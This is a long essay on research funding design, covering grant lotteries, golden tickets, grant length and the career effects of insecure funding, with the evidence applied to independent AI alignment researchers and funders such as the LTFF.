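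The method has weaknesses that an ordinary panel doesn't. In the example, the larger funder could notice that the smaller one is willing to pay the whole $150,000, take the project off its list and save $75,000. On Lightcone Commons, funders can keep changing their lists until everyone approves the result, and if the changes never settle, Oliver Habryka will propose a compromise or remove a funder. That should work among a few funders who know each other, but would be harder among hundreds. Evaluators also earn 2% of the money that funders send through them. The fee pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for persuading funders, which is easier with projects that sound impressive to people outside the field.

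The money is still concentrated. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were expected to be among the largest funders in the first round of Lightcone Commons. Many evaluators can therefore consider a strange idea, but the one who backs it must have won the confidence of one of a few donors.

### What happened in Austria

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) has run a partial lottery since 2019 in its 1000 Ideas scheme, which pays up to about €175,000 for two years of radically new basic research. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, examined the scheme's results and surveyed its applicants.

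Applicants submit seven-page proposals without their names. Two members of the fund's board score each proposal, and those with the highest averages go to an international jury. The jury can also consider any other proposal, including those on which the two scores differed widely. It recommends some for immediate funding and marks others as worthy of funding. The board then draws sealed letters to choose winners from the second group, about as many as the jury recommended for immediate funding. It does not tell winners whether the jury or the lottery chose them. By 2025 the scheme had funded 107 of 1,135 applications.

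The winners' work varied more in its success than that of scientists in the fund's main grant scheme. After allowing for differences between individuals and years, Vingre and colleagues found that the remaining variation in citations had a standard deviation of 3.01 for 1000 Ideas winners and 2.45 for winners of the main grants. They attribute the difference to the scheme. But the standard deviation for unsuccessful applicants to 1000 Ideas was 2.97, almost as high as for the winners, while for unsuccessful applicants to the main scheme it was 2.52. It is at least as likely that 1000 Ideas attracted people whose results already varied a lot.

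Winners did not gain more citations on average than scientists with the larger and longer main grants, and their papers were no more disruptive, but they started to combine fields in more unusual ways. They also reported €47.5 million in later funding connected with their projects, about three times the scheme's cost, though some would presumably have won grants anyway.

In the survey, 21% of winners said that their original approach had failed, 34% said that it hadn't, and 45% were still working on their projects. Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, rounds the failures up to about a quarter. Among winners who already knew the outcome, nearly two in five had failed. Most winners had no trouble publishing, even after changing direction, because they wrote about new methods or unexpected findings. A funder that wants risky work should expect a failure rate like this, and a much lower rate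 would suggest that applicants were avoiding risk.

The lottery's effect is hard to isolate. Vingre and colleagues found that an applicant's chances depended less on past citations and more on a record of unusual combinations when the draw was involved, but they warn that too few proposals reached the draw for precise estimates. The lottery probably didn't embolden many applicants, because only 60% of winners and 48% of unsuccessful applicants knew about it when they applied. Most in both groups said it hadn't affected their decision to apply or how they prepared their proposals. Winners talked more about other features, such as being able to apply without preliminary results and being judged on the idea instead of their reputation.

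The scheme also protects its applicants in a way that alignment funders usually can't. Applicants must hold at least a half-time post at an Austrian research institution, paid for by someone else, and the grant cannot support doctoral students. The fund reasoned that only people with a secure job could risk failing, and these outside salaries are part of why it can tolerate failure. Most independent alignment researchers would not qualify.

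FWF has accepted the recommendation to keep 1000 Ideas as a separate scheme, subject to its budget for 2027 to 2029. It has committed to anonymous review but has said only that a lottery is possible.

### New Zealand and Britain

Drawing lots also lets a funder run an experiment, because winners and losers differ only by chance. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn winners from a shortlist since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 researchers from its draws for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers and received 6% more citations.

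Those figures suggest that the money made no difference, but the study was too small to be sure. Its results are compatible with winners publishing anywhere from a third fewer papers to almost 40% more. People usually ask about lotteries whether they choose better or worse projects than a panel would have. The study also can't show this, because it compares researchers who got a grant with researchers who didn't.

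In Britain the lottery changed who applied. The British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences, introduced a draw for its small research grants in 2022. About 60% of applicants pass the quality check to enter the draw, a far larger share than in Austria. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. After the change, the share of applicants who were of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. More than 40 of the current award holders are independent researchers.

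Applications might have risen anyway, so Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, used the academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships as a comparison. They estimate that the switch brought in about 500 extra applicants a year, with numbers rising disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers. Emond works for the academy, but the design is reasonable, and such a large increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

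More applicants mean more ideas to choose from, but if the number of grants stayed the same, a 70% rise in applicants would have cut each one's chances by about two-fifths. Nobody has yet reported whether the new applicants propose riskier projects. The academy's grants last up to two years, so it has extended the trial to 2028 to see what the research produces.

### Golden tickets against runners-up

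Villum Fonden's programme has so far produced interviews and surveys about how its winners see risk, but no comparison of the winners' results with those of other proposals. Wang studied the question indirectly, using 10,625 papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. ICLR publishes every reviewer's score, even for rejected papers, and many of these papers later appeared elsewhere and were cited.

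Wang asked which rejected papers a funder should accept if it had a fixed number of extra places. One rule took the papers with the highest average scores. Another imitated a golden ticket by taking papers that one reviewer scored far above the others, after adjusting for the average score. Others took the papers with the highest single score or the most disagreement among reviewers. The table compares each rule with a random draw from all the rejected papers, with extra places equal to 10% of the papers the conference had accepted. Papers are rated from 0 to 100 based on their citations after two years.

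| Papers rescued | Average citation rank compared with a random draw |
|---|---|
| Best average score | +6.6 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 |
| One unusually keen reviewer | −1.1 |

The last two figures are too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Runners-up beat the papers with a lone supporter by 7.75 points. Wang also paired rejected papers with the same average score, only one of which had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. Across 698 pairs, the difference in citations was only 0.17 points.

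This is the most relevant evidence available to an alignment funder, because much alignment research is machine learning. It weakens the argument for golden tickets but doesn't refute it. A reviewer with only one ticket would choose more carefully than a rule based on gaps between scores, and might know things that the score doesn't capture. Supporters of golden tickets also hope for occasional breakthroughs, and Wang measured average citations, which could stay the same even if a few rescued papers did extremely well. The comparison also left out about three in ten of the rejected papers because they had no traceable citations.

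Disagreement among reviewers does not reliably indicate originality either. Wang cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed over conventional papers roughly as often as over novel ones. Reviewers may disagree about a proposal because it is bold, because it is vague, or because one of them misread it.

The results also pose a problem for lotteries. Even among rejected papers, reviewers' average scores predicted citations better than chance, so a funder that drew lots among all of them would discard useful information. Real lotteries draw only from proposals that have passed a threshold, where scores are closer together and probably less informative. ICLR's reviewers had an easier job because they judged finished papers, while grant reviewers have to guess how the research will turn out. Still, Wang's study is a good reason to set the threshold high, and to doubt a scheme that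 lets in more than half of its applicants if its main purpose is to find the best work.

### Quality and fairness

Many researchers worry that lotteries will fund weak projects. About half of the Austrian applicants, successful or not, associated the draw with a greater risk of this. The risk depends on how much information the funder gives up by not ranking proposals. In the example with 30 proposals competing for 10 places, suppose that half of the proposals would produce something useful. A draw would pick five useful projects on average. If careful ranking raised the proportion of useful projects chosen to 60%, it would pick six. The funder has to decide whether the sixth project is worth the extra reviewing, and whether ranking would also push out the oddest ideas.

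Others object on principle that applicants who spend weeks on a proposal expect someone to judge it, and that public bodies should be able to give reasons for their choices. Supporters reply that conventional competitions already contain plenty of luck, which Vingre calls "hidden randomness", and that a lottery at least makes the luck explicit. Applicants seem to accept lotteries in some settings. Within 1000 Ideas, 81% of winners and 57% of unsuccessful applicants considered a draw acceptable, but both groups were more doubtful about using one for larger grants. Alignment stipends are small by the standards of science funding, and most of the money comes from private donors, who don't owe the public an explanation the way a government agency does.

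Hiding applicants' names had much broader support than the lottery, with 97% of winners and 85% of unsuccessful applicants in favour. Younger researchers in particular thought it had helped them. Anonymity would be difficult to copy in alignment, where so few people work on some questions that a reviewer could often guess who wrote a proposal. One Austrian reviewer, in a field where only seven others could do the same work, guessed twice and was right once. Anonymity also hides the applicant's record, which is some of the best evidence that an unsupervised grant to one person will lead to anything. MATS found that the review scores for publications were the most consistent clue it had.

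Lotteries are also badly suited to renewals. A one-in-three chance of renewal is far below the 83% that made the untried method worthwhile in the example based on Manso's model, so it would push people towards methods that already work. A funder could avoid this by using lotteries only for first grants and telling the winners before they start what they would have to show to be sure of a second.

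## Whether grant terms change researchers or only the mix of applicants

Longer grants can lead to more adventurous research in two ways. They may change what a given researcher does, which is a treatment effect. They may also change who applies or wins, so that more of the funded researchers were adventurous already, which is a selection effect. If long grants work mainly through selection, a funder needs to get better at finding and choosing adventurous people, and may be able to do that without paying for the extra years.

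Suppose a funder makes 20 grants at a time. Bold researchers choose a risky project 60% of the time, and cautious ones 20% of the time. When the funder switches from one-year to three-year grants, the average number of risky projects rises from 8 to 10.4. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Bold grantees | Cautious grantees | Risky projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year grants | 10, of whom 60% take risks | 10, of whom 20% take risks | 8 |
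| Three-year grants that make everyone bolder | 10, of whom 72% take risks | 10, of whom 32% take risks | 10.4 |
| Three-year grants that attract bolder people | 16, of whom 60% take risks | 4, of whom 20% take risks | 10.4 |

The funder counts 10.4 risky projects either way, but the field's gain depends on whether the grants changed people or only attracted different ones. If the grants made people bolder, the field gains 2.4 risky projects. If they attracted six more bold people, the field gains only if those six would otherwise have given up or taken a different job. If the six would have done the same work with another funder's money, the field gains no risky projects, even though 20 three-year grants cost as much as 60 one-year ones.

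Grant terms can still be useful for sorting applicants. Carnehl and colleagues separate hidden actions (what researchers do with the money) from hidden information (what applicants know about their own ideas and the funder doesn't). Manso's model deals with hidden actions. A long grant could also help with hidden information if bold applicants wanted it more than cautious ones, but the best survey on the subject suggests that bold applicants want it less.

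### A survey with imaginary grants

The cleanest test of whether grant terms change researchers would be to choose the grantees first and then set their terms at random. A typical grant at a large American university is worth $300,000 over three years, so a trial of any size would be very expensive. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, surveyed professors about imaginary grants instead. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 American universities and analysed the answers of 4,175 who did research, in fields from medicine to history, 59% of whom had tenure.

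Each professor imagined unexpectedly receiving a grant that could pay for any research but had a fixed end date. A computer randomly set the amount at one of five values from $100,000 to $2 million, and the length at anything from two to ten years. Nobody had applied for the money, so the answers could reflect only treatment effects. From a list of five, the professors picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make. The table shows how often they picked each change, and Myers and Tham's estimates of how many percentage points that share would move if the grant were twice as long or twice as large.

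| Change | Share who picked it | Twice as long | Twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand current projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

The professors had to pick exactly two options, so these figures show how their priorities shifted, not whether they would do more research overall. The only clear effect of longer grants was to make the professors care less about speed. Larger grants also made them care less about speed, and made them more interested in expanding their existing work.

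Smaller grants seemed to favour new directions, but this finding is less certain, because it could plausibly be due to chance once Myers and Tham adjust for having run ten tests. They suggest that a small sum is enough to try something new, but that expanding the work soon requires people who are hard to find, such as a good postdoc. That fits the case for small exploratory grants, though the smallest hypothetical grant was larger than almost any LTFF stipend.

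The average effect of grant length on risk was close to zero because professors with and without tenure responded in opposite ways. Doubling the length of a grant raised the share choosing riskier projects by about 3 percentage points among tenured professors and lowered it by nearly 4 points among professors without tenure. The response was most negative among those outside the tenure system. Myers and Tham think that people without tenure plan around their contract or tenure decision rather than the length of the grant. Professors off the tenure track had contracts averaging about two and a half years, and those hoping for tenure were on average about two and a half years from the decision. Someone who will be judged that soon gains little from a grant that lasts eight years instead of four.

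The experiment randomly assigned grant terms but not tenure. Tenured professors are older, have more resources, and have already passed a selection process, so something other than job security may explain why they responded differently. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) notes that people often assume tenure encourages exploration, although its effect is unclear.

Even among tenured professors, the effects were small. Changes of the size funders usually make, around 15% to 30%, moved their choices by one or two points. Moving any of those choices by ten points took about an extra $2 million or eight more years.

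### What an extra year is worth

Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for a longer grant. Each saw a grant of two to five years with a stated amount, and a second of six to ten years with no amount. They had to name the sum that would make the two equally attractive. Myers and Tham assume that the value of a grant depends on its amount A and its duration D in years:

value = α × A^γ × D^(1 − γ)

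α is how much a particular researcher cares about grants in general. The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more money matters compared with time. They estimate γ at 0.77. A professor offered $500,000 over two years would therefore accept about $405,000 over four, giving up 19% of the money to double the time. At the average grant in the experiment, about $780,000 over three and a half years, one more year was worth roughly $57,000. Excluding the respondents most willing to trade money for time lowers that to between $34,000 and $54,000.

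In Myers and Tham's study, professors who valued money most relative to time tended to be older and more tolerant of risk, do more expensive research, draw more of their own salary from grants and find fundraising easier. A long grant with a modest budget should therefore appeal most to people who are young, cheap to fund and rather cautious. Myers and Tham conclude that grant terms probably matter more through selection than through treatment. They may be right, but this selection seems to work against a funder hoping to attract bold applicants. They inferred their conclusion from stated preferences, since nobody in the study had to decide whether to apply for a grant.

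### Stated choices and the HHMI result

Only 3.3% of the professors contacted finished the survey. Myers and Tham tested for response bias by randomly varying reminders and small rewards, which raised the completion rate from 1.9% to about 4.5%. They found no sign that people who needed more persuading answered differently. Respondents' universities had only about 5% less research money than those of everyone contacted. The sample is probably representative, but professors may not know what they would do with a windfall. The survey also let each professor decide what "riskier" meant. No journal version seems to have appeared since 2023.

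In the survey experiment, going from a three-year grant to a five-year one would raise the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects by only about two percentage points, whereas Howard Hughes (HHMI) investigators' output of top-1% papers rose much more than that of comparable scientists. The results may differ because HHMI changed the budget, the freedom to switch projects and the response to early failure as well as the grant's length. The professors in the survey considered a single grant, with no information about what would happen after it ended, so they could respond to its length and amount but not to a funder's tolerance for failure.

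HHMI also chose people who already had tenure or were close to getting it, the group that responded to longer grants in the survey. A bundle of terms could therefore have a large effect on elite researchers even if a single term has almost no effect on the average professor. The two results fit the sceptics' explanation equally well, that HHMI picked people who were about to do their best work anyway.

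### The NIH's longer, looser grants

The NIH has tried something close to the HHMI bundle on a much larger scale. In 2016 its National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which funds basic biomedical research, made its first Maximizing Investigators' Research Awards (MIRA). According to the American Society for Cell Biology's *MIRA at three years*, applicants describe the questions that interest them and their past work, without the list of specific aims that an R01 requires. The award lasts five years, and holders give up the right to most other grants from the institute. *NIGMS Director Highlights Uptake of MIRA Grant Mechanism, New Resources* (Seger, 2024) reports that by 2023, 54% of the institute's researchers with grants of this general type had a MIRA.

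MIRA is also much easier to renew. NIGMS's *MIRA Renewals* (2022) gives the rates for 2021:

| Applying for renewal in 2021 | MIRA | R01 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists renewing their first grant | 72% | 33% |
| Established scientists | 94% | 48% |
| All | 86% | 45% |

In the example based on Manso's model, the untried method was the better choice only when the chance of renewal was above 83%. MIRA's overall renewal rate is just above that threshold and the R01's is far below it, but the rate for scientists renewing a first MIRA is also below it. The rate for established scientists makes the scheme look more effective than it is, because they would probably have done well under any renewal rule. All of them had won their first MIRA in 2016 or 2017, when the institute accepted established applicants only if they held two of its R01s or one worth more than $400,000 a year.

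Small laboratories also had more reason to switch, because they typically gained both money and freedom, while large ones gained freedom but usually lost money. Among scientists who moved from R01s to a MIRA in 2021, those with less than $200,000 a year had a median increase of 28%, and those with $400,000 or more had a median cut of 11%.

Evaluations of MIRA grants have so far counted papers. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, describes in its *Washington Update* an initial comparison of MIRA holders with similar R01 holders. Established scientists with a MIRA published significantly more papers a year, and MIRA holders applied for fewer grants elsewhere in the NIH. This is good evidence that the scheme saves time but almost none about risk-taking, because cautious scientists would also publish more if they had fewer applications to write. The Good Science Project, an American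 group that works on science funding, makes a similar objection and would rather look for a rise in unconventional discoveries after about 20 years. Myers and Tham estimate that getting a MIRA instead of an R01 would change a professor's choice of strategy by about one percentage point, but they consider only the grant's length and amount.

### Who wins European grants

The European Research Council (ERC) offers a better test, because its data cover rejected applicants as well as winners. The European Union set it up in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research. About one applicant in ten wins a grant, which lasts five years and averages about €2 million. Winners choose their own topic and team.

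The European Research Council's grant terms attracted eminent researchers who were no more original than average. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) examined 10,036 applications from 2007 to 2013. Of the papers the applicants had written in the previous five years, 3.73% were among the 1% most cited in their fields, but only 1.01% were among the 1% most novel, which is what a random sample of the world's scientists would have produced.

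Veugelers and colleagues counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and scored it higher the less those journals had in common. About 14% of applicants had at least one paper in the top 1% by this score. They were less likely to win than applicants in the same field and country with the same number of papers. The table shows the estimates as chances of winning, assuming a 10% chance for an applicant with neither a highly novel nor a highly cited paper.

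| Applicant's papers in the previous five years | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None highly novel or highly cited | 10% |
| Highly novel only | 7% |
| Highly cited only | 20% |
| Both | 15% |

Raw success rates differ much less. The penalty shrinks under looser definitions of novelty, so it falls mainly on the most unusual researchers. It was larger for early-career researchers. The journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), adds that it was also larger for applicants outside the leading institutions. This version replaces "risky" in the title with "novel", which better describes what the study measures.

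Grant terms can attract original researchers whom reviewers then reject. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, studied a Swiss programme to which scientists with a record of novel work were more likely to apply than others. Reviewers gave these scientists lower ratings and funded them less often, which undid much of the benefit of attracting them.

### What winning did, and what losing did

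Veugelers and colleagues estimated the treatment effect by comparing how winners and losers changed between the five years before the application and the five years after. Losing finalists make the best comparison group, because about half of the finalists won. Winning made a clear difference to early-career researchers' chance of publishing a highly novel paper, but no detectable difference for established researchers.

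Losing finalists account for about three-fifths of that difference. On the statistical model's scale, they moved down by about 0.17, while winners moved up by about 0.11. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that novelty is not rewarded and were preparing safer applications for next time. The drop could also be a normal decline over a career, which the grant interrupted for the winners. If Veugelers and colleagues are right, a competition that rewards safe records can make a field more cautious overall, even while it frees the people it funds to take risks.

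The positive effect disappears when Veugelers and colleagues use a looser cut-off for novelty or a different measure of it, and it holds in the physical sciences and engineering but not in the life sciences. Five years is also a short time to start a new line of research and publish it. Winning a grant had no measurable effect, at any career stage, on the chance of writing a highly cited paper. This weakens a common defence of the ERC. A reply in Science|Business, a news service on European research policy, cites the grantees' many highly cited papers and Nobel prizes as evidence that the panels choose creative people. The panels evidently choose successful people, but this record doesn't show that they choose the most original ones or that the grants made them better.

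### Early-career winners and tenured professors

The European and American findings appear to conflict. In Europe, grants changed early-career researchers but not established ones, while in the American survey, longer grants made only tenured professors bolder. Some of the difference comes from measurement, since the European study counted unusual papers and the American survey asked about intentions. The effect on tenured professors was also small enough that the European study could easily have missed it.

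Job security may explain both. An ERC grant greatly helps a 35-year-old's career. It pays for a team for five years, and it shows universities that a panel of eminent scientists rated this person above nearly everyone else, which helps in getting a permanent post. For these reasons, Veugelers and colleagues expected young winners to respond more than established scientists, who already had secure jobs and other sources of money. The hypothetical American grant would not change a professor's contract, so an untenured recipient would still face the same tenure committee in the same year.

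On this reading, a longer grant encourages people to take risks if they already have a secure job or if the grant gives them one. It does little for people whose future depends on a decision someone else will make before the grant ends. No study has tested this directly, but it fits both sets of results better than the idea that young researchers are naturally bold or timid.

### Researchers with no tenure to win

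Independent alignment researchers could fall on either side of this line. They most resemble the professors off the tenure track, who also lacked security and responded worst to longer grants. But those professors had a salary, and grants paid only about a sixth of the average respondent's income, so an extra grant mainly changed their research budget. An independent researcher's grant is usually their salary, and a longer one postpones the next judgement of their work by the added time.

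The American survey is also a poor guide to the change that matters most to independent researchers. Its shortest grant lasted two years, longer than almost any LTFF stipend. Extending a six-year grant by two years may well not affect a professor's choices, but extending a six-month grant to two years could greatly affect the choices of someone with no other income. The professors' trade-off between money and time does not apply to independent researchers either. It implies that someone on $35,000 for six months would accept about $28,000 for a full year, which most people could not live on.

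The best terms for such people also depend on what else could end their support. A two-year stipend is unlikely to lead a researcher to take more risks if they expect to spend the second year applying for jobs at labs that judge applicants by how many papers they have published. A funder could ask applicants what they will need to show, to whom and by when, and make the grant last past that date.

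Selection is a greater worry. An open offer of two- or three-year stipends would attract both people with slow, unusual projects and people who mainly want security. Reviewers would have to tell them apart, and the ERC's panels penalised novel work most heavily when applicants had a short record or no famous institution, both of which are common in alignment. A funder could avoid attracting people who mainly want security by advertising short grants and offering longer ones, unannounced, to grantees whose work justified it. The LTFF did roughly this with Alexander Turner. But people whose ideas need two years from the start may not apply for a six-month grant.

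## What insecure funding does to careers

Manso's model shows why a researcher on a short grant might play safe. Insecure funding could also narrow research over a whole career. As the money runs down, the researcher stops work on the project to write applications and look for jobs, and spends the remaining time on whatever will look best in those applications, usually something quick and publishable. If no money comes, the researcher takes a job or starts a PhD, where somebody else has a large say in what they work on. If people with slow or unusual projects find renewal hardest, they will be more likely to leave, and the field will study a narrower range of questions even though nobody has changed their mind about which questions matter.

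Good evidence from academic science shows that people leave when their funding lapses or they narrowly miss a grant. The evidence that they lose time to applications and chase quick results comes mainly from researchers' accounts of their own careers. There is hardly any evidence on whether the people who leave had more unusual ideas than those who stay, although the argument that insecure funding narrows the range of research depends on that being true.

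### When the money arrives late

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens to laboratory staff when the NIH renews a grant late. It covers only R01 grants that the agency eventually renewed. For about a fifth of those that expired between 2005 and 2018, the new money started at least 30 days after the old money stopped, and half of those gaps lasted 88 days or more. Delays happen because Congress often passes its budget late, or because reviewers turn down a first application and the scientist has to revise it.

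Tham and colleagues used university payment records to identify who worked in each laboratory, then followed those people through American tax and census records. They compared how staff fared before and after the grant expired in laboratories with and without a funding gap. The laboratories with gaps do not seem to have been weaker beforehand, as they had published about 12 papers a year, against 9 for the others.

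The main sample was about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that depended on a single R01. After a gap in funding, they were 3 percentage points more likely to have no earnings in the United States, an increase of about 40% that lasted at least five years. About half of these additional people had left the country, and most of them published less than before. The increase was largest for graduate students and postdocs, at 6.1 points, while professors were unaffected. Staff who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than those in laboratories without a gap.

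Funding gaps did not harm staff in laboratories with a second R01, which is good evidence that the missing money caused the harm elsewhere. Gaps of one to three months did as much harm as longer ones, probably because people don't wait to see how long a gap will last. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had taken another job by the time the grant came through.

Independent alignment researchers are more like the postdocs than the professors, and they have no university to pay them between grants. Someone who applied to the LTFF a month before their stipend ended, and waited the average 54 days for an answer, would have gone more than three weeks without pay. But many of them could earn good money in industry at short notice, so a gap might end their research career without reducing their income much. Tham and colleagues recorded jobs, pay and publications but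 not what anyone worked on, so they can't show which ideas were lost when people left.

### Just above and just below the line

People who win grants differ from people who don't, so simply comparing their careers reveals little about the effect of the money. Comparing applicants near the funding cutoff avoids this problem. Many funders score applications and fund them in order until the budget runs out, so applications just above the cutoff are hardly better than those just below it. If the applicants on either side were alike beforehand and their careers then diverge, the funding decision is the likely reason.

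Funders don't always follow the scores exactly, so researchers often have to divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in funding rates. Suppose that 90% of applicants just above the line get the money, and so do 15% of those just below it. Ten years later, 60% of the first group and 51% of the second are still in research. Being above the line raised the chance of a grant by 75 percentage points and the chance of staying by 9, so the grant raised the chance of staying by 9 / 0.75, or 12 points. The method works only near the line, so it can't show how rejection affects somebody whom the panel ranked last.

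Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH R01 grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. All had applied between 1990 and 2005, and the two groups looked alike on ten measures beforehand. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Within a year, the share of scientists still active in the NIH system was about 11 points lower among those who had missed. Wang and colleagues estimate that one near miss led to a 12.6% chance of leaving the system for good, though some may have continued their research with other funding.

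Over the next five years, 16.1% of the papers by the losers who stayed were among the top 5% by citations, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers, even though the losers had less NIH money. Wang and colleagues suggest that failure taught them something or made them work harder.

A simpler explanation for the narrow losers' later advantage is that the weaker ones gave up. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the winners with the fewest highly cited papers until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion, and the losers still came out ahead. That correction may be too weak. Suppose each group starts with 100 people, and 20 winners leave for unrelated reasons while the 30 weakest losers leave because their work is going badly. Removing the ten weakest of the remaining 80 winners still leaves many who are no stronger than the losers who left. The same analysis at six other funders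 in Europe and North America does not consistently show an advantage for people who narrowly missed.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether a near miss changed what people worked on. They found no clear shift towards more novel research and only weak signs of one towards fashionable topics, which is slight evidence for narrowing.

### How an early award compounds

Winning a grant early can also help a researcher win later ones. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, followed recent PhDs who had applied for a Dutch early-career grant of €250,000. The funder kept strictly to its ranking, so the applicants on either side of the funding cutoff were easy to identify.

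| Later career | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Excluding the first award, the narrow winners received more than twice as much grant funding over eight years as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. Yet the award had no visible effect on their publications or citations. Bol and colleagues think reviewers may have treated the earlier grant as a sign of quality, or that winners may have had more time to write a good proposal.

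The losers also applied for the mid-career grant less often, though they were no more likely to have left academia or the country. Among those who did apply, 44% of the earlier winners and 25% of the earlier losers succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%. Their lower application rate therefore explains about 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups. Bol and colleagues suggest an inexpensive remedy, which is to tell applicants how close they came to winning.

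The Dutch gap is unusually large. Among applicants near the funding cutoff at the same six funders, 20% of early winners and 18% of early losers won a later grant, mostly because winners applied more often. If early success makes later success even slightly more likely in alignment careers, lucky timing will have lasting effects. The LTFF raised its bar sharply when money ran short at the end of 2022, so some people are probably in the field today because they applied in spring 2022 rather than the following winter.

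Funders can soften the effects of insecure funding by sharing applications they reject. The LTFF rejected an application from a commenter on *How to get into independent research on alignment/agency*, Wentworth's guide for newcomers, but the application circulated among other funders, and one of them offered a grant a few months later.

### Four years of trying

Moehn (2020), *I'm leaving AI alignment*, is the fullest account of an independent alignment career that ended. Moehn, a programmer in southern Japan with a bachelor's degree in computer science, spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher. Paul Christiano funded him for nine months of that time. Moehn settled on $5,000 a month and had to pay his own social insurance from it. His results did not persuade Christiano to continue, the LTFF and another fund turned him down, and he went back to software.

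Each application took him up to a week, while Wentworth needed about a day. Four week-long applications take up 15% of a six-month grant period, but 4% of a two-year one.

Moehn also chose projects to impress particular people. He began one program hoping that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research of this kind, would hire him. He improved another for Ought, a research nonprofit that had declined to hire him. He came to think that aiming for results and a job from the start was probably his biggest strategic mistake, and that he should have spent the first two years learning the basics of machine learning.

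In Manso's model, insecurity makes people stick with a method they know. Moehn did the opposite and kept changing projects, starting from scratch each time. He later wondered whether he should have stayed with programming-language theory, which already interested him, instead of moving to machine learning because it seemed more relevant. A field would also narrow if many newcomers dropped unusual interests for common ones.

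This is only one case, and Moehn blames himself for much of it. He says he wasted time, knew too little mathematics and lived too far from other researchers. He thought an hour a week with a patient mentor would have made a great difference, so a longer grant might not have been enough.

### Renewals and the missing senior stage

Some people who win grants stop applying. *Uncommon career advice*, by a writer who had closed AI Safety Support, an organisation that coached newcomers, describes several who had received money once or twice, found the process so unpleasant that they didn't apply again, and in some cases left the field. One person the writer knew was funded for a year and then refused, without meeting anyone who made either decision. The writer compares this to being "fired by someone I have never met".

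The writer objects mainly to uncertainty rather than delay. An answer promised in 30 days that takes 35 is worse than one promised in 90 that takes 85, because the applicant can plan around the 90-day promise, so the writer wants fixed rounds with firm dates. A grantmaker replied that rounds suit neither the grants that take a long time to assess nor those that must be decided within days, which include some of the most valuable.

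Others complain that independent work doesn't advance their careers. One researcher at a nonprofit laboratory described it as the default for people no organisation had hired, and doubted that many would become senior researchers without experienced colleagues to learn from. The same researcher added that even a mediocre PhD ends in a title, while two years of failed independent work look bad on a CV. Another, working alone in London, found it hard to know when to drop an idea and try something else.

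It remains unclear how commonly researchers move from one temporary position to the next. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, about one in nine went on to another fellowship. But independent researchers can become senior without taking a job. The progress note *Understanding Trust* (2026) is by a researcher funded through Manifund who ran a project for newcomers in 2025 and planned to mentor MATS fellows the following summer.

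Moving into an organisation doesn't always bring security either. Arkose, which talked to machine-learning researchers about safety, applied to every major funder in its area over a year. It closed with little money left, having received almost no feedback. The founder of a start-up building tools for automated safety research gave up in early 2026, after spending about $5,000 a month of personal savings while waiting on six-month grant cycles. The founder concluded that a grant too small for the job can do harm by keeping someone going without letting them finish.

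Universities, at least in the United States, offer less protection from insecure funding than they did. Singer (2026) writes in *Amid funding uncertainty, neuroscientists report a mix of cynicism, persistence* that US agencies have cut budgets and delayed or cancelled grants, and that the neuroscientist Nicole Rust has started to treat uncertain funding as normal.

### Savings, children and who is missing

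Short grants suit some households better than others. One software engineer with a spouse and two children ruled out grants of 6 to 12 months because they couldn't risk being unable to pay rent. Moehn decided for family reasons not to leave Japan for a research hub. Self-employed grantees in the United States also lack the unemployment insurance that employees have.

Some people with children have found ways to manage insecure funding. The commenter who found another funder after a rejection had started alignment research as a hobby alongside a full-time job and children, and found it exhausting. Another researcher kept a job until a one-year grant was final, and had so far secured each renewal well before the money ran out.

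*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes people taking strange financial risks to work on alignment full-time, while more cautious people take ordinary jobs. People who are willing to go without a salary often just have savings or a well-paid partner, neither of which makes their research more original, so a funder who hopes this pattern will favor exploratory research might be disappointed. Caution may also be a useful trait in people who work on safety.

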